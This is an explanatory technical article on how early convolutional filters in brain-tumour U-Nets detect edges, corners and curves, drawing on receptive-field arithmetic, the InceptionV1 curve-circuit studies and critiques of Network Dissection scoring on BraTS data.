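# Edge and Keypoint Detectors in the Early Layers of Medical Segmentation Networks

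## U-Nets, filters and low-level concepts

Medical image segmentation is the task of giving every pixel of a scan a label, such as tumour, healthy tissue, vessel or background. *Image Segmentation Using Deep Learning* (Minaee, Boykov et al., 2020) treats it as pixel-by-pixel classification, which makes it harder than classifying a whole image. Convolutional neural networks now do much of this work. The best-known family in medicine is the U-Net, which has an encoder that shrinks the image step by step, a decoder that expands it again, and links between the two. The first layers of such a network respond to simple local patterns. Edge detectors respond where brightness changes sharply in one direction, and keypoint detectors respond at isolated points, such as corners, where it changes in more than one. The network learns these detectors during training. The fullest catalogue of them comes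 from a 2020 study that drew a graph of the concepts inside a brain-tumour U-Net.

A new scanner changes the noise, contrast and sharpness of the images, and early filters respond to those properties. Knowing what the filters detect therefore gives engineers a starting point when the outlines go wrong after a change of scanner. Clinicians have a related concern about where a network will fail on diseased patients. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (dos Santos Silva and Comin, 2026) argues that predicting these failures requires knowing whether the network finds a blood vessel by its anatomical continuity or only by its brightness. In *Segmentation Ability Map*, He, Feng and colleagues (2022) built a tool for measuring hidden layers, partly to help developers improve their networks and users trust them to the right degree.

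### One slice through a U-Net

BraTS is a public collection of brain-tumour MRI scans with expert outlines. It includes four scans of each patient: T1, T1 after an injection of the contrast agent gadolinium (T1Gd), T2, and T2-FLAIR, which suppresses the signal from free fluid. The scans are aligned, so each pixel position in a horizontal slice of 240 by 240 pixels has four brightness values. The network receives the slice as one image with four channels, much as a colour photograph has three.

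A filter is a small grid of learned weights that slides over its input. In the first layer it spans 3×3 positions in all four channels, so it has 36 weights. At every position the network multiplies the 36 brightness values under the filter by their corresponding weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces any negative result with zero. Each filter produces one grid of results, called its feature map. He and colleagues point out that a map with high values over healthy tissue and low values over the tumour separates the two just as well as the reverse, because a later layer can give the map a negative weight.

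The original U-Net (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) has 64 filters in its first layer. A second 3×3 convolution follows, and each of its filters spans all 64 maps and so has 576 weights. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each 2×2 block, which halves the width and height of every map. The encoder applies this pattern of two convolutions and a pooling step four times, doubling the number of filters at each level. A slice 240 pixels wide shrinks to 120, 60, 30 and then 15. The bottleneck, at the bottom of the network, applies two more convolutions to this coarse grid. In the original network it has 1,024 maps, each with very little spatial detail.

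The decoder runs the other way. At each level it doubles the resolution, halves the number of maps, and places beside them the encoder maps of the same resolution, which a skip connection has copied across. Two more 3×3 convolutions then work on the combined stack, so fine position from the encoder meets coarse context from below. A last 1×1 convolution turns the 64 values at each pixel into one score per class. The softmax function converts those scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the pixel takes the most probable label. The whole network has 23 convolutional layers. (The original convolutions used no padding and lost a few pixels at the image border each time. Many later versions pad the border with zeros, and the sizes given here assume that they do.)

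Ronneberger and colleagues wanted the original U-Net to separate touching cells in microscope images, so they weighted errors in the thin strip of background between neighbouring cells much more heavily than errors at ordinary pixels. Training therefore put unusually strong pressure on the network to get edges right, which is missing when a tumour network is trained with an unweighted error.

Two scores measure how well a predicted region P matches an expert's region E:

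Dice = 2 |P ∩ E| / (|P| + |E|)

IoU = |P ∩ E| / |P ∪ E|

Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. IoU (intersection over union) is the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover. Both run from 0 to 1, and IoU is lower whenever the overlap is partial. They always rank two predictions for the same region in the same order, since Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). The same border error lowers both scores far more for small lesions than for large ones. For a disc of radius 20 pixels, a prediction that is one pixel too wide all round but otherwise perfect has a Dice of 0.95 and an IoU of 0.91. For a disc of radius 5, the same error gives a Dice of 0.82 and an IoU of 0.69.

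### How much of the image one unit covers

Each value in a feature map depends on only part of the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the receptive field as the region of the input that produces the feature, and they derive its size from the layers in between. Taken one layer at a time, the calculation is:

r ← r + (k − 1)j

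Here r is the width of the receptive field and j is the spacing of the layer's input grid, both in image pixels, and k is the width of the layer's filter. Both r and j start at 1. The first 3×3 convolution gives r = 1 + 2 = 3 and the second gives 3 + 2 = 5. Pooling counts as a layer with k = 2, so r rises to 6. It also leaves neighbouring values two image pixels apart, so j doubles and the next convolution adds 4 pixels instead of 2. *IDSD* (2026) sets out the same recurrence for a U-Net encoder of any depth. With four pooling steps, the recurrence covers 14 layers and gives a final field 140 pixels wide.

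| Encoder level | Filters per layer in the original U-Net | Grid spacing j | Field after first convolution | Field after second convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 128 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 256 | 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 4 | 512 | 8 | 52 | 68 |
| 5 (bottleneck) | 1,024 | 16 | 108 | 140 |

BraTS images have one pixel per millimetre, so the values in the last two columns are also in millimetres. A first-level unit covers a square at most 5 mm wide, which can contain part of a tumour's border, but a tumour 40 mm wide does not fit in any unit's receptive field before the fourth level. A first-level filter reported to "detect tumour" can only be responding to a brightness pattern within 5×5 pixels that happens to be common in tumours.

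The figures in the table are upper limits, and the pixels inside a receptive field do not affect the output equally. After two 3×3 convolutions, nine paths lead to the output from the central pixel but only one from each corner. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, and that the area with significant influence, the effective receptive field, is only a fraction of the theoretical one. A pixel's influence is measured by how much an output value changes when that pixel changes slightly.

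Dos Santos Silva and Comin trained 160 versions of a U-Net to outline blood vessels in microscope images of mouse cortex and photographs of the human retina, varying filter sizes, gaps within filters and pooling. The effective receptive field levelled off at around 20 pixels, whatever the theoretical receptive field. In a second test, they trained only on patches cut from the images. Performance on the mouse images stopped improving at patches of 32×32 pixels. On the retinal images it kept rising with patch size, perhaps because a whole retina has landmarks such as the optic disc, though they say the reason is unclear.

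Vessels are thin, and other targets behave differently. Loos, Pardasani and Awasthi (2024), in *Demystifying the Effect of Receptive Field Size in U-Net Models*, compared ten U-Nets with about 31 million weights each and theoretical receptive fields from 54 to 570 pixels (measured through the decoder to the output, so not comparable with the encoder figures above). For lungs on X-rays, which stand out by contrast alone, the smallest field did about as well as any. For foetal heads, nerves and thyroids on ultrasound, and for kidneys on MRI, the Dice score rose with the field and usually levelled off when the field was a little smaller than the object. Tests on artificial images explain the difference. When the network had to segment plain grey shapes, every field size gave a perfect score. When the images contained only the outlines of the shapes and the network still had to label the interiors,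 small fields did worse, because a pixel deep inside an empty outline looks the same as one outside it and an edge detector with a short reach cannot distinguish them.

This arithmetic does not hold exactly for U-Nets that use instance normalisation, which rescales each feature map by its own mean and spread across the whole image, or across the whole tile when a large image is processed in pieces. Every later value then depends a little on every pixel in that image or tile. In *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization* (2025), predictions changed strongly with tile size for this reason, and *SWITi* (2026) notes that adding a margin of extra image around the tile does not remove the effect, however wide the margin. The effect on early detectors seems limited, because distant pixels act only through two numbers per map. These numbers can strengthen or weaken an edge response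 everywhere at once, but they cannot convey what shape lies 50 pixels away.

### Edges, corners, keypoints and textures

An edge is a line of points where brightness changes sharply across the line and hardly at all along it. It has an orientation and a polarity, which is the direction of the change from dark to bright. A curved edge changes orientation along its length. A corner is a point where two edges of different orientation meet. A keypoint is any isolated point where brightness changes in more than one direction, such as a corner, the tip of a line or a small bright spot. A texture is a fine pattern that repeats over an area, such as mottling, and has no single border.

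Whether a unit can distinguish a curved edge from a straight one depends on its receptive field. The outline of a round tumour 40 pixels across departs from a straight line by about 0.16 pixels over a stretch of 5 pixels, which noise would hide. It departs by about 1.3 pixels over 14 pixels, and by 8 over 32. First-level units would therefore probably respond to a tumour border of that size as they would to a straight edge, and units would become sensitive to its curvature from the second level on. Sharper bends, like those of a small vessel, could register earlier.

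Dos Santos Silva and Comin tried to separate the contributions of these cues. They trained a small classifier (not a U-Net) to tell vessel from background in patches of 9×9 pixels. Shuffling the pixels within each patch, which destroys texture, lowered accuracy by 0.1%. Shuffling and also evening out the brightness lowered it by 7.1%. Accuracy was 7.3% higher on patches that included some vessel border, with a quarter of their pixels in the background, than on patches from inside the vessel. The test sets held only two or three hundred patches each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but borders and brightness clearly mattered more than texture in these images. A U-Net given only the vessel outlines, plus centrelines so that thin vessels did not vanish, reached a Dice score of only 45%, against 90% with the full images.

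All of these are low-level concepts because they are defined by local geometry or intensity, and one can recognise an instance without knowing which organ is in the picture. Tumour core, ventricle and optic disc are anatomical concepts, for which the surroundings matter. On a T2 scan, the fluid-filled ventricles and the swollen tissue around a tumour are both bright, so their borders can look the same through a window 5 pixels wide. Automatic methods make mistakes over similarities of this kind. *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification* (Baid, Ghodasara and colleagues, 2021) lists vessels that run through swollen tissue and are mislabelled as tumour among common errors. A vessel full of contrast agent and a strand of active tumour are both bright on T1Gd, and only their course through the brain distinguishes them.

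### BraTS images and tumour labels

BraTS started in 2012 as a competition. *BraTS orchestrator* (2025) describes it as a response to the many models that could not be compared because they were built on private data. It began with 50 cases of glioma, the most common primary malignant brain tumour, and had 2,040 by 2021. The scans come from many hospitals with different machines and settings. The organisers align each patient's four scans to a common template, resample them to 1 mm cubic voxels and remove the skull. The 1 mm grid somewhat overstates the resolution of the data. *Identifying the Best Machine Learning Algorithms for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Bakas, Reyes and colleagues, 2018) reports that the original slices were up to 5 mm thick and that some were taken in different planes. Resampling fills the gaps by interpolation, so the same border can be sharp along one axis of an image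 and blurred along the other.

The labels, as Baid and colleagues define them for 2021, go mostly by appearance:

| Region | What it contains | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | Tissue that takes up contrast agent | Brighter on T1Gd than on T1, and brighter than healthy white matter |
| Necrosis | The dead centre of the tumour | Dark on T1Gd |
| Oedema | Swollen tissue around the tumour, including tissue that tumour cells have invaded | Bright on T2-FLAIR |
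| Tumour core | Enhancing tumour and necrosis | The part that surgeons typically remove |
| Whole tumour | Tumour core and oedema | The full extent of the disease |

The organisers say that these regions are image-based and do not match strict biological entities. Some of the borders are close to low-level concepts by construction. Bakas and colleagues advised annotators to find the enhancing tumour by setting a brightness threshold inside the core, separately for each patient, which puts the border where T1Gd brightness changes. The outer border of the whole tumour may miss the sharpest change in brightness by a pixel or more, because annotators could draw it on every third slice, fill in the slices between and smooth the result. Often there is no sharp change, because gliomas grow into healthy tissue, and surgeons and radiologists disagree about where they end. By 2021 annotators corrected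 the combined output of three earlier networks, one of them a U-Net, instead of starting from a blank scan, so the expert outlines are not fully independent of U-Nets.

The labels have also changed between editions. Up to 2016, solid tumour that does not take up contrast had its own label. The organisers dropped it in 2017 and merged that tissue with necrosis, because some annotators overestimated it and the images often gave little evidence for it. *Brain Tumor Segmentation with Special Emphasis on the Non-Enhancing Brain Tumor Compartment* (2026) explains that the 2021 edition counts the same tissue as oedema, so it no longer belongs to the tumour core. Later changes were smaller. Enhancing tumour went from label 4 to label 3 in 2023, and the 2025 data described in *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) add a label for the cavity left by surgery. The 2021 change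 is the one that matters for matching filters to regions, because a filter whose responses follow the edge of the tumour core under the 2018 labels can miss that edge under the 2021 labels, even on the same scan.

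## How convolutions detect edges and keypoints

The gradient of an image at a pixel is a pair of numbers that measure how fast brightness rises from left to right and from top to bottom. Together they form a vector that points across the edge, and its length gives the edge's strength. Subtracting the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right gives an estimate of the first number, but a single pair of pixels is noisy. The Prewitt filter, a hand-designed edge filter much older than deep learning, adds up this difference over three neighbouring rows. A second version adds up the vertical difference over three neighbouring columns.

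```
V (vertical edges)      H (horizontal edges)
 -1   0   1              -1  -1  -1
 -1   0   1               0   0   0
 -1   0   1               1   1   1
```

On a vertical border where brightness steps from 0 to 1, V gives 3 and H gives 0. If every pixel has independent noise of the same size, summing three rows instead of using one triples the signal but increases the noise only by a factor of √3. But the filter works best on edges that stay straight for three pixels.

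The weights of each filter add up to zero. Over a flat patch of brightness c, the output is c times the sum of the weights, so a filter with any other sum would also respond to plain bright tissue. Training does not force a learned filter's weights to sum to exactly zero, but a small remainder has little effect. Weights that sum to 0.2 give 0.2 on a flat patch of brightness 1, compared with about 3 on an edge. In a U-Net that reads four MRI channels, the weights can also sum to zero across channels instead of within each one. A filter with positive weights in the T1Gd channel and equal negative weights in the T1 channel gives zero wherever the two scans have the same brightness. It responds to tissue that has taken up contrast agent, whether or not there is an edge nearby.

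V gives 3 when the dark side is on the left and −3 when it is on the right. ReLU turns the −3 into zero, so the edge with its dark side on the right disappears from the feature map. To detect both edges, the network needs another filter with all the signs reversed. A later layer can add the two maps, and since ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v) = |v|, the sum responds to a vertical edge of either polarity.

### Corners and the structure tensor

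The classical definition of a corner uses the structure tensor, a 2×2 matrix that collects gradients over a small window. With v and h for the two filter responses at each pixel, and each sum running over the window, it is:

```
M = | Σv²   Σvh |
    | Σvh   Σh² |
```

Its larger eigenvalue measures how much brightness changes along the direction of greatest change, and the smaller one measures the change at right angles to it. Two small eigenvalues mean a flat patch, one large and one small mean an edge, and two large ones mean a corner. At a single pixel the smaller eigenvalue is always zero, because the determinant v²h² − (vh)² is zero. A single gradient has only one direction, so detecting a corner requires combining gradients from several pixels.

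Three small images, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright, illustrate this. Brackets mark the central pixel.

```
vertical edge        corner               diagonal edge
0  0  1  1  1        0  0  0  0  0        0  0  0  0  1
0  0  1  1  1        0  0  0  0  0        0  0  0  1  1
0  0 [1] 1  1        0  0 [1] 1  1        0  0 [1] 1  1
0  0  1  1  1        0  0  1  1  1        0  1  1  1  1
0  0  1  1  1        0  0  1  1  1        1  1  1  1  1
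```

| | Vertical edge | Corner | Diagonal edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| V and H at the centre | 3 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| V one pixel below, H one pixel to the right | 3 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Eigenvalues of M over the central 3×3 pixels | 54 and 0 | 37 and 19 | 46 and 0 |

The corner and the diagonal edge give identical responses at the central pixel, but the structure tensor separates them because it pools responses from nine pixels. The Harris corner detector of 1988 combines the tensor's two eigenvalues into one score by taking their product and subtracting a small multiple of the square of their sum. With a multiplier of 0.05, the corner scores 546, the vertical edge −146 and the diagonal edge −106.

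### A corner unit built from two layers

A convolutional layer cannot compute M directly, because it adds weighted inputs and never multiplies one input by another. A unit that adds the V and H responses at the same pixel and subtracts 3 does not distinguish corners from diagonal edges. It gives 0 on the vertical edge and 1 on the corner, but it also gives 1 on the diagonal edge and would respond along that edge's whole length.

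Reading the two responses in different places solves this. The vertical border continues below the corner, so V reaches its full 3 there. The horizontal border continues to the right of the corner, so H reaches 3 there. On the diagonal, both values fall to 1 because the edge lies farther from those positions. A second-layer unit that gives each of these two values a weight of 1, sets every other weight to zero, and subtracts 4 therefore outputs 2 on the corner and 0 on the other two images. The first level of a U-Net's encoder has two stacked 3×3 layers, which together cover 5×5 pixels, so it is deep enough for a corner detector.

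The unit slides over the whole image, so the threshold must also work away from the central pixel. On the diagonal image, the sum rises to 4 just outside the edge, so the threshold must be at least 4. Edges at some other angles can exceed 4. For example, an edge that drops three pixels for every two it moves sideways can reach 5. No straight edge can reach 6, because that would need two bright pixels with the same midpoint as two dark ones, and a straight border cannot separate such pairs. Raising the threshold to 5 therefore rejects straight edges at every angle, and the unit then fires only at the corner pixel.

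Contrast is harder to handle because raising the brightness of the bright side from 1 to 2 doubles every response, so a plain vertical edge reaches 6. The ratio of the structure tensor's eigenvalues avoids this problem because it doesn't change with contrast. A network can reduce the problem by giving a negative weight to V above the central pixel. V is still 3 there for a straight edge but only 1 for a corner, so the negative weight lowers the response to the edge more. Layers that normalise each feature map also help, though they rescale the whole map rather than each edge separately. A real corner detector would probably still respond to some strong straight edges.

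A single filter is enough to detect small bright spots, which are also keypoints. A filter with weights of 8 at the centre and −1 at the eight surrounding positions sums to zero. It gives 8 on an isolated bright pixel, 5 at the corner above, and 3 on both the vertical and the diagonal edge.

### From short edges to curves

A curve detector extends the corner unit to more orientations and positions. The border's direction changes gradually along an arc, so a unit can put positive weights on near-vertical edges where the arc is near vertical, on diagonal edges where it has turned by 45 degrees, and so on along the arc. Negative weights at the same positions can lower the total when edges have the wrong orientation. A straight edge matches only part of this pattern, so it gives a weaker total.

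The closest studies of such units concern InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained to assign one label to each photograph in ImageNet. It has no decoder, does not draw outlines, and was not trained on medical scans. Starting in March 2020, a group based mostly at OpenAI published its findings about this network in *Circuits*, a series of articles in the online journal Distill.

The group sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers into families. For each unit, they looked at artificial images optimised to excite it, photographs that excited it, and the weights connecting it to the layers before and after. They describe the families as working categories, and they spent only a few minutes on some units. The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast units and Gabor filters, which are striped edge filters that fade towards their margins. The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs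 with opposite signs, as one would expect with ReLU. The second layer combines these pairs into units that respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark.

The second layer's filters are only one pixel wide, so they cannot combine edges from different positions. As the corner example would predict, corner detectors and tiny curve detectors first appear in the third layer, which has 3×3 filters. About a quarter of that layer's units detect lines. Names like "corner detector" may describe what excites a unit better than what the network uses it for. Later layers often seem to use the fourth layer's triangle and other angle units as general detectors of several edges, or as one of many cues for a convex outline.

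### Reading a curve detector from its weights

The group's best-studied family consists of ten curve detectors in the fifth layer. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that these units respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. They also found that in the 5×5 grid of weights linking a curve detector in the fourth layer to one of similar orientation in the fifth, the positive weights themselves form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The fifth-layer unit adds up evidence for smaller curves that run in the same direction as the large curve at each point along it. Fourth-layer detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path.

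Each of these grids is the product of two successive filters, and multiplying them out ignores the ReLU between them. The group also could not explain the role of many smaller weights.

The weight patterns rotate with the preferred orientation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats the ten detectors as rotated copies of one feature and describes similar families of edge and line detectors. Edge and line families repeat after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down, while curve families need a full turn. Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which half the units had 16 rotated copies by design. It classified photographs very badly because it had not been tuned, but it still learned curve and boundary detectors that resembled InceptionV1's.

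Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their interpretation of InceptionV1's curve circuit most strictly by rebuilding it. In *Curve Circuits*, they set the weights of a small artificial network by hand, following the algorithm they had inferred from InceptionV1. Its curve units responded approximately as the learned ones did over a range of radii and orientations. This agreement would be hard to explain if they had misread the main part of the circuit, but it does not establish what the many small weights do.

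These curve units also need a wide receptive field. The receptive-field recurrence, applied to InceptionV1's filters and pooling steps, gives widths of 19 pixels in the third layer and up to 91 in the fifth. A 91-pixel field is wider than those at the fourth level of the original U-Net's encoder and narrower than those at its bottleneck. A tumour outline with a radius of 20 pixels bends more sharply, so detecting it would require a smaller field.

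### Testing with artificial curves

A unit that fires on photographs of clocks might be detecting either curves or clocks. Drawings help to tell which, because they can show a curve and nothing else. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) rendered curves of many orientations and curvatures and recorded how strongly each unit responded. Some drawings raised a unit's response to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changing the colour and brightness made little difference.

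Neuroscientists have long described cells in the visual cortex with tuning curves, which plot a cell's response against one property of the stimulus. Cammarata and his co-authors made the same plots by rotating photographs that excited one of the units. Each unit's response formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one unit faded, its neighbour took over. They also drew the responses to artificial curves around a circle, so that the angle gives the orientation of the curve and the distance from the centre gives the strength of the response. These radial plots show two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Units that respond to curves in two different orientations partly fill them. (Gorton's sparse autoencoders later recovered curve features for some of the missing orientations, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) reports.)

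The radial plots also show that curve units in the third and fourth layers respond weakly to a curve rotated 180 degrees from the preferred one. Curve units in the fifth layer lack this response, which fits the negative weights from opposing curves.

The group used angles to test whether the units respond to curves in particular or to any shape with the right orientation. A curve unit responded to an angle when one side lined up with the unit's preferred curve, and it responded most when both sides roughly fitted. The response grew as the group gradually rounded the angle. Straight edges within a narrow range of orientations also produced a partial response. A weak response from a curve detector could therefore come from a curve, a corner or an edge, and a threshold that keeps only strong responses removes much of the ambiguity.

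The units are also sensitive to barely visible changes in a drawn curve, which moved their response by several standard deviations. The group saw the same problem in edge units as early as the second layer. Slight differences in resampling or noise might have a similar effect in medical scans, but the group did not test this.

For one unit, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curve, imperfect curve, curve in an opposing orientation, and no curve, without seeing how the unit had responded. The strongest responses came almost entirely from curves. However, the unit fired at only 11% of positions, and mostly weakly. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average output. The group attributes the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, and it did find subtle curves in many photographs that Cammarata had labelled as having none. Still, Cammarata was part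 of the group, and he labelled photographs for only one unit out of ten. The group reported no recall figure because most photographs labelled as curves fell in the range where the unit fired weakly or not at all, so labelling errors would have dominated the result. The name "curve detector" is therefore well supported for strong responses, but there is much weaker evidence that the unit catches most of the curves in ordinary images.

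### Other networks and later work

Olah and his co-authors found curve detectors in three other classifiers (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) and in networks trained on photographs of places, though they call this evidence anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Each detector responds most strongly to curves at one angle, and together they cover all angles. Finding curve detectors in other networks makes it less likely that they are a by-product of InceptionV1's particular design.

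The evidence for U-Nets is more indirect. The arithmetic of edges and corners applies to any network with small filters and ReLU, but it shows only that such detectors are possible. Segmentation also requires more precise positions than classification does. A classifier can work without the exact position of an edge, and InceptionV1's second layer already begins to lose it. Because a U-Net has to place its outline to the pixel, and its skip connections carry the early maps straight to the decoder, its early units might stay more sensitive to position.

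Research on circuits has since turned largely to language models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes how many researchers moved on to transformers, though it still uses the curve detector as its example of a feature. In vision, later work has tried to automate what the Distill group did by hand. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) builds on the curve studies and removes connections from a network while preserving a chosen feature, leaving the circuit that produces that feature. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) notes that work on vision models has mostly examined neurons, channels or features, while work on language models has moved towards tracing individual connections.

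In June 2026, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues made the most direct revision to the earlier account of curve detectors. In *Structuring Sparsity*, they argue that InceptionV1's separate curve units each capture part of one continuous representation. They trained a model to rewrite the network's activations as a sum of a few parts, each a block of 16 numbers that can vary together. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation, and its values traced a closed loop as the researchers rotated an artificial curve through a full circle. Three wave patterns accounted for 89% of the variation: those repeating once (59%), twice (18%) and three times (12%) per turn.

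If they are right, the number ten is arbitrary, and another training run could divide the same circle among eight or fourteen units. The results of the drawn-curve experiments would still hold for each unit. But listing every orientation as a separate concept would overstate the number of concepts, because the orientations are all values of one property. The same caution applies to edge detectors in a U-Net that differ only in direction.

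## Matching a filter to the image regions it responds to

Drawn curves are useful for testing a unit already suspected of detecting curves. For a filter nobody has examined, researchers usually begin with real images. They mark the pixels where the filter responds most strongly and look for a named region that covers the same pixels.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this comparison into a score. They merged several labelled collections of photographs into one, Broden, with labels for objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they collect its responses at every position in every image and choose a threshold T that only 0.5% of the responses exceed. They then enlarge the unit's feature map to image size, filling in values between grid points by interpolation, and keep the pixels that reach T. These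 pixels form the concept mask M. If L is the region that carries a given label, and both sums run over the images, the score is:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The unit takes the name of the label with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

That cut-off is low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Bau and colleagues never justify it, and that even their best examples reach only about 30%. Scores are low partly because masks and labels differ in size. If a mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a label covers 12.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.04 even when the whole mask lies inside the labelled region. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. A stable ranking is enough for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but it gives little support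 to the name of any one filter.

They also asked raters to look at 15 images per unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and decide whether a name described most of the patches. The units came from AlexNet, an image classifier, trained here to recognise places. Among the fifth-layer units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, although they accepted 82% of the names that other people had written for the same units. Bau and colleagues attribute the gap to Broden, whose colour and texture labels fit only a minority of first-layer units. *CoSy* (2024) also points out that the method can only return concepts from its labelled dataset, and only one per unit. Broden has no label for a vertical edge, so even a perfect vertical-edge detector is named after a colour or texture, or gets no name.

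They also tested whether single units are the right things to name. They replaced the 256 fifth-layer units with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that a later layer could undo, so no information was lost. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Single units in that layer therefore match nameable concepts far better than arbitrary mixtures do. This result may not apply to edge filters, because adding the Prewitt filters V and H gives a filter that responds most to diagonal edges, and that filter is just as easy to name as either original.

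### Three brain-tumour networks

Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, applied Network Dissection to three networks trained on slices from BraTS 2018. Two were U-Nets with encoders based on the classifiers DenseNet and ResNet. The third, SimUnet, resembled the ResNet version but had no residual connections (shortcuts around individual layers) and no skip connections. On 48 held-out scans, their Dice scores for whole tumour were 0.83, 0.79 and 0.74 respectively. Natekar and colleagues wanted to compare common designs rather than reach the best possible accuracy.

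They made two changes to the method. They kept the top 1% of responses instead of the top 0.5%, because this gave the best-looking masks and the best Dice scores for the labelled regions. They also cleaned each mask by removing isolated specks and keeping only the largest connected region inside the brain.

Natekar and colleagues found one filter in the ResNet version whose mask matched the whole tumour and another whose mask matched the oedema. The other two networks had similar filters. One of them, SimUnet, has no skip connections, so a filter can match a tumour region without them. They give an IoU score for each labelled example from the ResNet version, but not the cut-off they used or how many filters passed it. They also claim that the whole-tumour filter works on any image like those in the dataset, but showing this would require scores across many patients. The examples make it plausible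 that such filters exist, but give little evidence of how common or reliable they are.

A third filter in the ResNet version seemed to respond to white and grey matter, for which BraTS has no labels. Natekar and colleagues identified this concept by eye and report no independent raters. They find it notable that the network learned a concept nobody had taught it. A simpler possibility is that the filter responds to moderate brightness in one of the four channels. With the skull removed, the brain lies on an empty background, so such a filter would pick out healthy tissue without representing it as anatomy.

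The size of the mask adds to the doubt. If brain tissue fills a quarter of a slice, it covers 14,400 pixels. The top 1% of responses amounts to 576 pixels, or 4% of the tissue's area. A mask could cover most of the white and grey matter only in a slice where the filter responded far more widely than usual.

Some later writing states the result more strongly. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* takes it to show that segmentation networks work in modules that people can understand. But a mask shows only where a filter responds. To show that the network relies on the filter to find oedema, someone would have to remove the filter and see whether the oedema outline gets worse. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises this objection against Network Dissection in general.

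### How mask size limits the score

The overlap of two regions cannot be larger than the smaller region, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger one. For a mask of m pixels and a labelled region of g pixels, this gives:

IoU ≤ min(m, g) / max(m, g)

A BraTS slice has 57,600 pixels, so a mask of the top 1% has 576 pixels on average. A mask of that size cannot have an intersection over union above about 0.19 with a 3,000-pixel tumour, even if the mask lies entirely inside the tumour.

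The limit can be higher on individual slices if the threshold is computed from the whole dataset. Suppose a filter fires only on tumours and a third of the slices contain one. Its mask then averages 1,728 pixels on those slices, and the limit rises to 0.58. If the threshold is computed from each slice separately, every mask has about 576 pixels and the limit stays at 0.19. Natekar and colleagues describe a distribution over the entire dataset, but in their formula the threshold is a function of the individual image. Either way, one can't interpret a score from this method without knowing the size of the mask.

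Two other measures distinguish a small mask from a misplaced one. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, report the share of the mask that falls inside the labelled region and the share of the region that the mask covers. For a selective filter whose 576-pixel mask lies wholly inside the 3,000-pixel tumour, these are 100% and 19%. An unselective filter whose 3,000-pixel mask overlaps the tumour by 966 pixels has the same IoU, but only 32% of its mask falls inside the tumour.

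### Scoring edges and keypoints

Nobody outlines edges or corners by hand in a brain scan, so a researcher who wants to score a low-level concept must compute the reference region. One option is to run a classical detector over the image, such as the Prewitt filters for edges or the Harris score for corners. An edge detector marks every edge in the slice, including those of the ventricles and the outer rim of the brain. The other option is to use the border of the expert's tumour mask, which isolates the medically important edges but can be slightly inaccurate.

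A small offset lowers IoU much more for a thin line than for a filled region. Two one-pixel-wide lines offset by one pixel do not overlap, so their IoU is 0. Widening both to three pixels raises the IoU to 0.5, or to 0.2 if the offset is two pixels. Because line width can determine the score, anyone reporting an IoU for an edge filter should also report the width.

An edge filter also responds to edges in only some directions, so on a round tumour it might fire along only a quarter of the border. Even if it detects that quarter perfectly, its IoU with the complete border is 0.25. A fair reference for this filter contains only the parts of the border that run in a direction it detects.

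Without a computed reference, the method can label an edge filter as a detector of an anatomical structure. Suppose a disc-shaped tumour has a radius of 20 pixels, and a filter's mask is a three-pixel band along the tumour's border. The mask scores 0.125 against the filled tumour label, which is three times the cut-off used by Bau and colleagues. Their rule would therefore count the filter as a whole-tumour detector, even though its mask leaves out nearly all of the interior.

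Keypoints cause further trouble because they are small and scattered. If a filter marks 40 corners with separate spots of nine pixels each, keeping only the largest connected region reduces its mask from 360 pixels to nine, or one corner. The previous step, which removes isolated specks, may already have deleted the other spots. For an edge filter, the same procedure keeps the longest unbroken edge, which in a skull-stripped scan could well be the rim of the brain. The cleaning makes sense for a tumour, which usually forms one compact region in a slice, but it makes the published masks nearly useless for finding keypoint detectors.

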